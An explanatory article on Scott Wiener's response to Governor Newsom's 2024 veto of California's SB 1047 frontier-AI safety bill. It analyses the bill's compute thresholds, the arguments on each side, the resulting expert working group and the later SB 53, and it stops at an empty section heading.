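# Scott Wiener's statement on Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047

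## The bill, the veto and what Wiener said

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest artificial intelligence models, on 29 September 2024. Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator from San Francisco who wrote the bill, called the veto a setback for the oversight of powerful companies in a statement the same day.

The dispute mattered well beyond California. The state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to Newsom's (2024) *SB 1047 Veto Message*. Congress had passed no law on the safety of the models the bill would have covered, and Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, wrote that SB 1047 would have set a de facto national standard. Newsom accepted that the risks called for rules. His main objection was to the bill's size-based threshold, which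 would have determined which models it covered by the computing power or money spent on training them.

### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied only to a "covered model". Until 2027, a newly trained model counted as covered only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing when training began.

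Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, would have created a new covered model only if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A start-up that spent $5 million adapting another company's model would therefore not have taken on a developer's duties. From 1 January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set both computing thresholds by regulation and revised them every year. The dollar thresholds would have stayed in place, rising with inflation.

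The bill aimed at a narrow class of disasters, under the name "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- losses on the same scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
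- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or materially enable it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere did not count.

The bill required developers, before they began training a model, to guard it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol covering tests, safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown. They had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and public safety, and show the Attorney General the full version on request. The shutdown requirement, which some news reports called a "kill switch", applied only to training runs and copies under the developer's control, not to copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

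Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Reasonable care is a standard from negligence law. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models.

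The bill also required each developer, from 1 January 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Developers had to tell the Attorney General about incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour), within 72 hours of learning of them. Employees could take concerns about violations or unreasonable risks to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and the bill barred developers from silencing or punishing them for it.

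The Attorney General could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum would be about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a violation before it caused harm.

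The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's regulations and guidance. The Governor would have appointed five members, including experts in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity, and legislative leaders would have appointed the other four. The bill also included plans for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster meant to give researchers and start-ups low-cost access to computing power. Wiener's press release on the veto said the bill "established" CalCompute, which overstates it. The bill would have created a consortium to draft a framework for the cluster, but only if a future state budget funded it.

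### Passage, supporters and opponents

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 30–9 the next day. (Wiener's press releases from those two days give 49–15 and 29–9 instead of these official tallies.) Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. In the 80-seat Assembly that means 54 votes, six more than the bill had won, and the Legislature never overrode the veto.

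Not all the companies that the bill would have regulated opposed it, but OpenAI (2024) did so outright in a letter to Wiener of 21 August. The company supported the aim of safe development but wanted the federal government to regulate the most advanced models. It argued that weapons risks are a national security matter and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. As evidence that federal efforts were under way, it cited the safety commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House in July 2023. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic reported in *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is slightly too strong, since the letter singles out the provisions on weapons and on state enforcement. However, OpenAI's objection is that a state would enforce them, and the letter hardly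 discusses what they would have required.

Google and Meta both sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta argued that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development and deployment, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Meta restated its opposition after the final vote (CalMatters, 2024). Trade groups representing Google and Meta lobbied against the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley*, an NPR story published by Michigan Public.

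Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first offered to support the bill if the Legislature amended it. The August amendments adopted many of its suggestions, removing a proposed Frontier Model Division and cutting back the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this" and did not formally endorse the bill. It liked the duty to publish safety protocols and be honest about them, because nothing in existing practice stopped a company from misleading the public about its own tests. It still worried about vague auditing rules, the Attorney General's power to seek early court orders, short deadlines for incident reports and whistleblower provisions open to abuse.

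Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok chatbot, endorsed the bill. He called it a "tough call" and reasoned, in Brice's account, that the state should regulate AI like any other technology that puts the public at risk. The most prominent scientific backers were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the methods behind current AI and have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. On 7 August they wrote to state leaders with the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell to declare "strong support". *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) described the bill as the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and stressed that it contained no licensing scheme.

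Within Newsom's own party, the most influential opposition came from Congress. On 15 August eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives urged Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him: Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Scott Peters. Members of Congress seldom intervene like this over a state bill. Much of their case concerned open-source models, which developers release for anyone to download and alter. They thought it unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do with their products", as quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

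The amendments did not persuade them. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly on 19 August that the changes were real improvements, and that they would support CalCompute and the whistleblower protections. But they argued that the science of testing AI systems for danger was too immature to support such a restrictive law, and that developers would respond by closing off their models or moving elsewhere. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had not signed the joint letter but issued a separate statement calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", as quoted by Silicon Republic in *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Politico reported a suggestion that her criticism was related to a possible future race between Wiener and Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat. Pelosi flatly denied the connection on the radio station KQED.

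### Wiener's statement

Wiener posted his response on social media, and his office published it in full as a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. The bill's sponsors included the same text in their own joint release.

Wiener opened his statement by calling the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" whose decisions affect public safety and "the future of the planet". He added that the companies themselves acknowledge that the risks are "real and rapidly increasing".

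Wiener then turned to voluntary commitments, the safety promises that AI companies have made but are not legally required to keep. He granted that the large laboratories had made "admirable" ones, but objected that such promises "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He had made this argument for the bill all along. When the bill passed in August, he called it a "light touch" measure in his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* and said it turned the companies' existing promises into law. OpenAI had cited the White House commitments as part of a federal effort that made a state law unwise, but Wiener thought a law was needed because such commitments could not be enforced.

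Without the bill, Wiener said, companies building an extremely powerful technology "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". He partly blamed Congress, citing its "continuing paralysis" over regulating the technology industry. Lofgren, by contrast, said that Congress and the administration were both acting on AI governance when she praised the veto the same day in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

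Wiener then responded to Newsom's reasons in a sharper tone. He accused the Governor of arguing that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and that the risks are urgent but "we must move with caution". He wrote that some of the "leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill, and that it was "patently absurd" to suggest it lacked a basis in empirical evidence. He also complained about the timing, saying he would have welcomed this input from the Governor's office during the legislative process, "when there was time to make changes to the bill".

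Wiener ended the sentence containing that complaint with a concession, saying he was "glad to see the Governor agree" that the risks are real and that California has a role in reducing them. He then said he looked forward to engaging with the Governor's "AI safety working group" in the coming year, so that the state could act "before a catastrophe occurs". Newsom had set up the group, which he announced that same Sunday, and would run it.

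He next called the veto "a missed opportunity for California to once again lead on innovative tech regulation". He cited data privacy and net neutrality as precedents, two areas where California had passed its own law and Congress had not. He concluded that "we are all less safe as a result". Lofgren and Eshoo did not accept the comparison. They said they had protected California's privacy laws against federal override, but they still thought the state should defer to Congress on the subject of SB 1047.

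At the close of his statement, Wiener claimed that the debate over the bill had "dramatically advanced the issue of AI safety on the international stage", though he named no foreign government or law that it had influenced. He also claimed that it had forced major laboratories "to get specific" about the protections they could offer, and the August letters give this some support. Anthropic listed three things it wanted from any such law: public safety practices, incentives that make those practices effective, and as little collateral burden as possible. OpenAI was specific mainly about which federal bills it preferred. Wiener also credited the debate with giving a voice to groups "from Hollywood to women's groups to youth activists", and ended by promising that "we are not going anywhere".

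### What the sponsors added

Three advocacy organisations had sponsored the bill, which in California means helping to develop and promote it. Each added a statement to Wiener's. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety", arguing that catastrophic threats might materialise quickly. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation, spoke for young people who would live with the consequences of "what gets broken along the way", and rejected the idea that the state had to choose between safety and innovation.

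Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action went further than Wiener, reading the bill's defeat as proof of the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Wiener had criticised the companies and the veto message but had not said that lobbying explained the Governor's decision. Olle also cited public opinion, putting support for the bill at 80 percent of voters nationally in the group's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). The sponsors' joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), put support at 77 percent of California voters and listed unions, more than 120 employees of leading AI companies and over 4,000 people who had called the Governor's office in September to ask him to sign.

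## Newsom's objections and Wiener's answers

### The veto message

Newsom's main objection was that SB 1047 regulated AI models according to their cost and the amount of computation behind them rather than the risks they pose. He thought the bill would give the public a false sense of security, because small, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered. He also objected that it would hold large models to stringent standards even when they performed only the most basic functions, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, took part in critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

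Newsom did not explain why partial protection would be worse than none, but he could have argued that legislators who have just passed a landmark law feel less pressure to pass another, and that a regulator who watches only the biggest developers learns little about the rest. If the danger then came from a small laboratory, the state would have put its effort and the industry's money in the wrong place.

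Newsom also would not accept a solution that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not define the phrase, but it probably means a study of what models can do now and how quickly their abilities are growing. He noted that the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was already developing guidance on national security risks, and that California agencies were analysing how AI might threaten the state's critical infrastructure. He had also signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

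Newsom's veto message omits much of the industry's case. In its *Request for Veto* (2024), dated 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce complained of unrealistic guarantees, liability regardless of culpability, intrusive customer checks and shutdown requirements, none of which Newsom raised. He did take up an objection the Chamber had made in June, recorded in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications.

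### Three invented models

The following hypothetical cases show which models would have met the bill's threshold. At an assumed price of $1 million per 10^24 operations, a model would reach the bill's two conditions, 10^26 operations and $100 million, at the same point.

- A company spends $150 million training a general-purpose language model and sells it only as a tool for summarising documents. At 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the bill covers it.
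- A laboratory spends $2 million training a model on biological data, and the model turns out to be good at suggesting changes to viruses. The bill does not cover it.
- Another company takes the summarising model and spends $40 million training it further to write software. That is 4 × 10^25 operations, above the bill's limits for modifications, so the result is a new covered model and this company takes on a developer's duties.

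The summarising tool looks like the overreach that Newsom described. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required the tool's developer to test it for the ability to cause mass casualties, pay for a yearly audit and send the Attorney General a yearly compliance statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

However, these duties would have fallen on the developer alone. A law firm that used the tool to summarise contracts would have owed the state nothing, because almost all the obligations applied to developers and operators of large computing clusters, as the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains. "Only summarises" also describes the product rather than the model, and a thief who stole the weights would get everything the model could do. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported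 the bill, argued more generally that rules about functions come too late because people can quickly turn a sufficiently capable general model to any function.

A better example for Newsom would be a $150 million model that can only predict the weather. An earlier draft of the bill included a "limited duty exemption" for developers who could give reasonable assurance before training that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The Chamber objected that nobody could know this before training the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption in June 2024, reasoning that it made little sense to exempt some large models from a bill based on the premise that large models are risky. After that, the weather model's developer would have faced the same testing and auditing duties as every other developer above the bill's threshold.

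The biology model is a harder case for Wiener, since biological weapons were among the first harms the bill listed. The model's $2 million cost is one-fiftieth of the bill's $100 million threshold, and state regulators could not have fixed this because only the Legislature could lower the threshold. Ordinary negligence law would still have applied. The bill would also have protected employees who reported any dangerous model, covered or not, but only if their employer had also developed a covered model. Employees of a laboratory whose only model was the $2 million one would not have had that protection.

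The modified model presents a problem because it takes little training to change a model's behaviour. If the company had spent $8 million instead of $40 million, it would have had no developer's duties, even if the extra training had removed the original safeguards. The committee recognised this problem in June. OpenAI had said that its models began to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many. To address the problem, the final bill required the original developer to describe in its safety protocol how its tests accounted for possible modifications.

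### Too far and not far enough

Wiener did not defend the threshold in his statement. The $100 million figure appears only in his office's background notes below the statement, as a description of which models the bill would cover. He replied to the objection by saying that Newsom thought the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", which treats the two complaints as incompatible.

Newsom's two objections are compatible. If a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, a law based on size will cover harmless models, such as the weather model, and miss dangerous ones, such as the biology model.

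Extending the bill to small models to fill the gaps Newsom objected to would have put the costs of testing and auditing on start-ups and university laboratories, which can least afford them. Twelve days before the veto, Newsom had expressed concern about "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", as quoted by the law firm Covington & Burling. A broader bill would have made that effect worse. If the gaps were his concern, he could have signed the bill and asked the Legislature to fill them the following year.

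In his message, Newsom hints at regulating AI by how people use it. Such a rule would leave the summarising tool alone and apply to systems that make decisions in hospitals or run parts of the power grid. It would do little about the biology model, because someone who downloads that model to design a pathogen is not deploying it in a high-risk environment that an inspector could visit beforehand. Judging every model by its "actual risks" would work better in principle, but learning those risks requires testing, and the law would then have to determine which models need it. A separate, much lower threshold for models trained on biological data would have closed this gap while sparing most start-ups, but Newsom did not propose one.

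### The defence Wiener had already made

Wiener had defended the threshold twice that summer. On 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), he answered the start-up investor Y Combinator, which had argued that a computing threshold might not capture the risks of future models. He said that he understood the concern, but that 10^26 was a clear way to exempt many models that current evidence showed could not cause critical harm. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same number. Wiener added that the state could change the threshold after 2027 as the science developed, and that he had introduced the $100 million condition partly to avoid covering start-ups.

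On 11 August, Wiener defended the focus on size more directly in a letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He wrote that the focus on the largest models was "intentional" because they had the greatest potential for both benefit and harm. The reasoning is that a large general model can do many things, including some its developer never planned, while most cheap models can do few. After the veto, the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom thezvi quotes, called low barriers to entry for start-ups and small businesses a very good reason to treat the most expensive models differently.

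Size also has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate it before training begins, and the bill's design relied on this. The bill's first duties, such as guarding against theft and writing a safety protocol, applied at that point, when nobody could yet test what the model would be able to do. The Chamber had made much the same observation when it attacked the limited duty exemption. If capabilities cannot be known before training, a law that starts before training needs some other trigger, and planned computation is an obvious candidate.

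Opponents also had practical objections. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) argued in June that the cost of a training run is not always easy to state, and that regulators would have a reason to go through companies' finances. It also argued that falling prices would make the rule unfair, because a company that trained a model just above the cost threshold would stay regulated indefinitely, while a competitor could train a similar one more cheaply six months later and avoid regulation. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz said in the firm's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* that rules written around a fast-improving technology become obsolete "incredibly fast".

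The point about prices is the strongest of these. If the cost of computing halves, a run of 10^26 operations will cost $50 million and the bill will no longer cover it, though the resulting model will be as capable as before. Yearly updates to the computing threshold would not restore coverage. The Assembly committee had acknowledged this and said the Legislature might have to change the dollar figure.

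Overall, the threshold was a reasonable first filter with one badly inflexible part. It would have spared nearly every small developer, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, listed the scope of developers covered among opponents' misrepresentations. Wiener could have made these points in his statement on 29 September. He later kept a computing threshold in SB 53 and reserved the fuller duties for developers that also had annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

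### Evidence and expertise

Newsom accepted that California might well have to act alone, especially without action by Congress, but said that any such approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Wiener replied by pointing to the bill's expert authors.

The authors' expertise gives a layperson some reason to think they knew the evidence, but it does not answer a demand for that evidence. There were also experts on the other side, including several Stanford professors whom Wiener had met, according to KQED's *California Blinks*. A governor who asks why the threshold is 10^26 operations wants evidence connecting that amount of training to danger, and the authors' reputations don't provide it.

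Wiener had a better answer available in his response to Lofgren, who had accused him in August of addressing "hypothetical existential risks". He cited press reports that national security experts had found AI models rapidly approaching a dangerous level of capability in building biological weapons. An expert who had tested one model intensively said that such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" within a year. This is one person's impression, but it is at least some evidence of how fast the tools were improving. Wiener also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified their own models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as a potential threat.

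That material helps to show that the risk was real and growing, but does much less to show that 10^26 operations was the right threshold. There was some evidence about models below the threshold. Wiener said that developers had tested the publicly released ones for highly hazardous capabilities, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. There were no models above the threshold to test. The committee estimated that the most advanced models of June 2024 had been trained with roughly a tenth as many operations. It conceded that models trained with 10^26 operations might prove completely harmless, and that one trained with 10^25, the European Union's threshold, might someday prove dangerous.

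Newsom was right that the bill's computing threshold was partly a guess. But his veto fit poorly with his demand for evidence, because the bill's testing and record-keeping duties would have produced much of the missing evidence. When revising the threshold each year, the state would have had to consider how much computation had gone into models that proved likely to cause critical harm. The bill also would have required the state's safety guidance to be consistent with that of the US AI Safety Institute, whose evidence-based work Newsom held up as an example.

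Newsom also applied his standard unevenly. On 17 September he said he was weighing which AI risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical (Bloomberg, *Newsom Says He's Concerned About Chilling Effect of AI Bill*, 2024). But his own leading objection, that small models "may emerge" as equally dangerous, was hypothetical, and he cited no evidence for it.

### What the Governor's office said, and when

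Wiener expanded on his complaint about late input, telling KQED that the Governor's office had not engaged with his office as the bill moved through both houses. But he said he had met with some of the bill's most vocal opponents, including Andreessen Horowitz and the large technology companies, and had made significant changes in response to constructive criticism. This is only Wiener's account, and KQED's story includes no reply from the Governor's office.

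There had been time to work on the bill before the veto. Wiener published a detailed outline in September 2023, a year earlier. In a letter of 20 May 2024, Wiener (2024) asked for help improving the bill and pointed out that more than three months remained for discussion and amendments.

Newsom's most widely reported remarks came in September, after the Legislature's final vote. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports what he said at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. He said that the bill had "created its own weather system" and that he wanted regulation that "supports risk-taking, but not recklessness". Speaking with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, who is godfather to Newsom's oldest child, he said "I want to maintain our dominance", though he also felt a responsibility to address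 the more extreme concerns about AI. In an interview that month, he described SB 1047 as the kind of bill where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was".

In these remarks, Newsom worries that regulation might make California lose its lead. He does not mention the small models that the bill would have missed, which were prominent in his veto message. If Wiener's account is accurate, he therefore had a fair complaint, because he learned of the Governor's main stated reason too late to do anything about it. But the argument itself could hardly have surprised him, since Y Combinator had put a version of it to him before July and he had answered it.

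### Common ground and reactions

Newsom and Wiener largely agreed on the need for action. Newsom wrote that he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. He called for safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and clear, enforceable consequences for bad actors, which is close to what SB 1047 proposed. He also rejected the view that the state had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. On that point he sided with Wiener against the bill's opponents OpenAI and Lofgren, who had both wanted the federal government to lead.

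thezvi thought this agreement made the veto harder to explain. He saw the bill's main effect as requiring anyone who spent $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow a safety protocol, and Newsom had just said that safety protocols must be adopted. To test the Governor's sincerity, he asked whether a lower threshold, or none, would have made Newsom more likely to sign. He thought the answer was obviously no, and that Newsom had really acted out of concern for the industry, under pressure from lobbyists or because he hoped to become president.

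The test is a good one, and the Dreamforce remarks support his answer. But it concerns Newsom's motives, and an insincere objection can still be correct. The bill would not have covered the $2 million biology model, whatever Newsom privately thought. The three explanations are also guesses. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, gave KQED a more charitable explanation. He said few people in Sacramento had the technical knowledge to predict the bill's effects, and with so many people in the industry warning of harm, a veto may have looked like the safer step.

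Gary Marcus, a scientist, author and critic of the industry, told KQED that amendments had watered the bill down and that its value was mainly symbolic. He still thought the veto signaled to Silicon Valley companies that they could "cause enormous chaos" and probably never have to fix it.

Opponents welcomed the decision, but partly for reasons that Newsom had not given. Nancy Pelosi thanked him for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate", as quoted in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The bill put its duties on big tech and left most small developers alone, and Newsom had criticised it for being that narrow. Her praise makes more sense as a defence of start-ups and academics who build on models that large companies release openly, and who feared that the bill would make those companies stop. OpenAI said it appreciated Newsom's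 commitment to California's leadership in AI innovation and looked forward to working with the state on deepfakes, child safety and AI literacy. None of these involves the kind of catastrophe that Newsom had said California could not wait for before acting.

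## How the veto led to the working group and SB 53

### Newsom's three experts

In his statement, Wiener offered to engage with the Governor's "AI safety working group", which Newsom had already decided to set up. The California Governor's Office press release *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), issued on the day of the veto, named the three people Newsom had asked to lead the work. They were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and then co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice and then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy research organisation; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, then dean of computing and data science at UC Berkeley. KQED noted in its report on the veto that Li had opposed SB 1047.

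Newsom asked them to help the state develop "workable guardrails", with a focus on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. The lack of such an analysis was one of his reasons for vetoing SB 1047. He also promised to keep working with the Legislature on the subject in its next session.

The veto was probably not the only cause of the working group. Newsom's office said the project built on a partnership that began after his 2023 executive order on generative AI, and he could have convened the same experts after signing the bill. Wiener's statement did not contribute to the group's creation.

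In December 2024, the working group's three leaders said they planned to publish a first draft early in 2025 and a final report by the summer, for both the Governor and the Legislature (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2024). The draft came out on 18 March and drew more than 60 comments. Its expert reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had both campaigned for SB 1047. Newsom released the final report on 17 June, and the California Governor's Office (2025) called it "groundbreaking".

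### What the working group recommended

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose what they know about their models' risks and outsiders get the means to check those disclosures. The report took no position on any particular bill.

Newsom had demanded empirical evidence, and his experts interpreted the term broadly to include simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons, as well as harms that had already occurred. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. They also thought the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

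However, the group gave Newsom little trajectory analysis. It relied mainly on an international scientific report led by Bengio, which found that experts disagreed about whether AI capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. The group did not choose between these forecasts, but recommended policies that would produce better evidence, as SB 1047's testing duties would have done.

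Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to publish more about how they acquire training data, their safety practices, their security practices, their testing before release, and how people use their models afterwards. They cited a 2024 index that scored major developers on openness. Developers averaged 31 percent for measures to reduce risk and 15 percent for the effects of models after release. Bommasani and colleagues favoured publication over private reports to the government because journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to spot harm.

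The group thought disclosure was not enough without outside assessment, because developers do not fully understand their own models' risks. It valued independent evaluators because they are numerous and diverse and have no commercial ties to the developer. Its most concrete proposal was a legal safe harbour for safety researchers, who risk bans or lawsuits because many companies' terms of service prohibit their work. It also supported third-party verification in general terms but did not specify yearly audits like those in SB 1047.

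The group recommended an incident reporting system like those for aviation accidents and vaccine side effects, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It advised starting with a narrow, clearly defined set of harms, because regulators in other fields had sometimes received so many reports that they missed important ones. Agencies could then widen the criteria as they learned.

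The group also recommended clear protections for whistleblowers. Many existing laws protect only people who report violations of the law, and a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking the law. The group therefore suggested that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports of risk more broadly. It left open whether to include contractors, which would strengthen accountability but cost developers more.

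### What it said about thresholds

Newsom's experts agreed with part of his criticism of SB 1047. They wrote that thresholds based on training computation "should not be used alone". Such thresholds are a poor guide to how people will use a model, need frequent updates as training becomes more efficient, and don't count the growing share of computation used when a model answers questions. The experts strengthened this criticism after the March draft, although some commenters had defended the thresholds as useful and necessary.

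The group did not reject thresholds based on training computation, though. Developers can estimate training computation in advance, there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it, and companies that run computing facilities may be able to verify it. The group concluded that such thresholds, if legislators used them at all, might work best as an "initial filter" to identify developers that deserve a closer look.

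The group was also wary of thresholds based on company size. It called generic ones "generally undesirable" because a small company can build a highly influential model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown, while a huge company in another industry might only be experimenting with AI. But it said an exemption based on revenue or staff numbers could be appropriate if the aim was to protect start-ups.

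The working group saw more promise in thresholds based on risk test results or on a model's effects in use. These fit the purpose of a safety law more closely, but the group acknowledged that nobody had settled which tests were trustworthy enough, and that developers may not know how people use their openly released models. The group wanted legislators to provide a way to change both the number and the measure itself, whichever measure they chose.

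### A narrow bill, then a broad one

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), without waiting for the working group's report. The bill was then little more than a statement of intent. "We can't wait until the summer to introduce a bill," he said in KQED's *California Lawmaker Ready to Revive the Fight Over Regulating AI*, adding that he would look closely at the recommendations and might include some or all of them. Starting early was sensible because the Legislature passed the bill in mid-September, so a bill introduced after the June report would have had about three months to get through both houses.

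The bill that took shape that spring had two main parts, both from SB 1047: protection for whistleblowers and the plan for CalCompute. Even Lofgren and Eshoo had supported both. According to a California Legislature analysis, the early text protected employees who reported critical risks or false statements about how a developer managed those risks. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) dates the Senate's 37–0 vote to pass SB 53 to 28 May.

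On 9 July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener announced a much larger version of the bill in his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. It would now require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and to report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General. He credited the working group's recommendations and said the bill would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. A week earlier, the US Senate had voted 99–1 to remove from a federal budget bill a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

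The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then strengthened the bill in some respects, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on 16 July. It added yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. It required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model but, unlike SB 1047, did not require them to be able to do so. It also limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, to protect start-ups.

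### The late cuts

The San Francisco Public Press reported that legislators weakened SB 53 on 29 August and again by 5 September, the second time with dozens of deletions and additions. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said the changes came out of discussions with the Governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. The Governor's office took part this time, whereas Wiener had complained a year earlier that it had not engaged with him while there was time to change SB 1047.

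Legislators made the cuts to "address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors lost whistleblower protection, and the bill's special protection for employees now covered only those whose work involved the risk of critical safety incidents. Instead of publishing their assessments of risks from models used inside the company, developers would send the state confidential summaries.

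The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September 2025. The Senate agreed to the final text by 29–8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), close to the margin of its final vote for SB 1047 a year earlier. Newsom signed the weaker bill on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 after the July hearing | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage rule | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training computation | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in annual revenue | Over 10^26 operations; full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
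| Safety duty | Take reasonable care; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Write, implement and publish a safety protocol | Write, publish and comply with a safety framework |
| Audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut models down | Must disclose whether it can | No requirement |
| Incident definition | Events that demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm, such as theft of weights | Includes any theft of weights | Includes theft of weights only if it results in death or injury |
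| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

### Which incidents count

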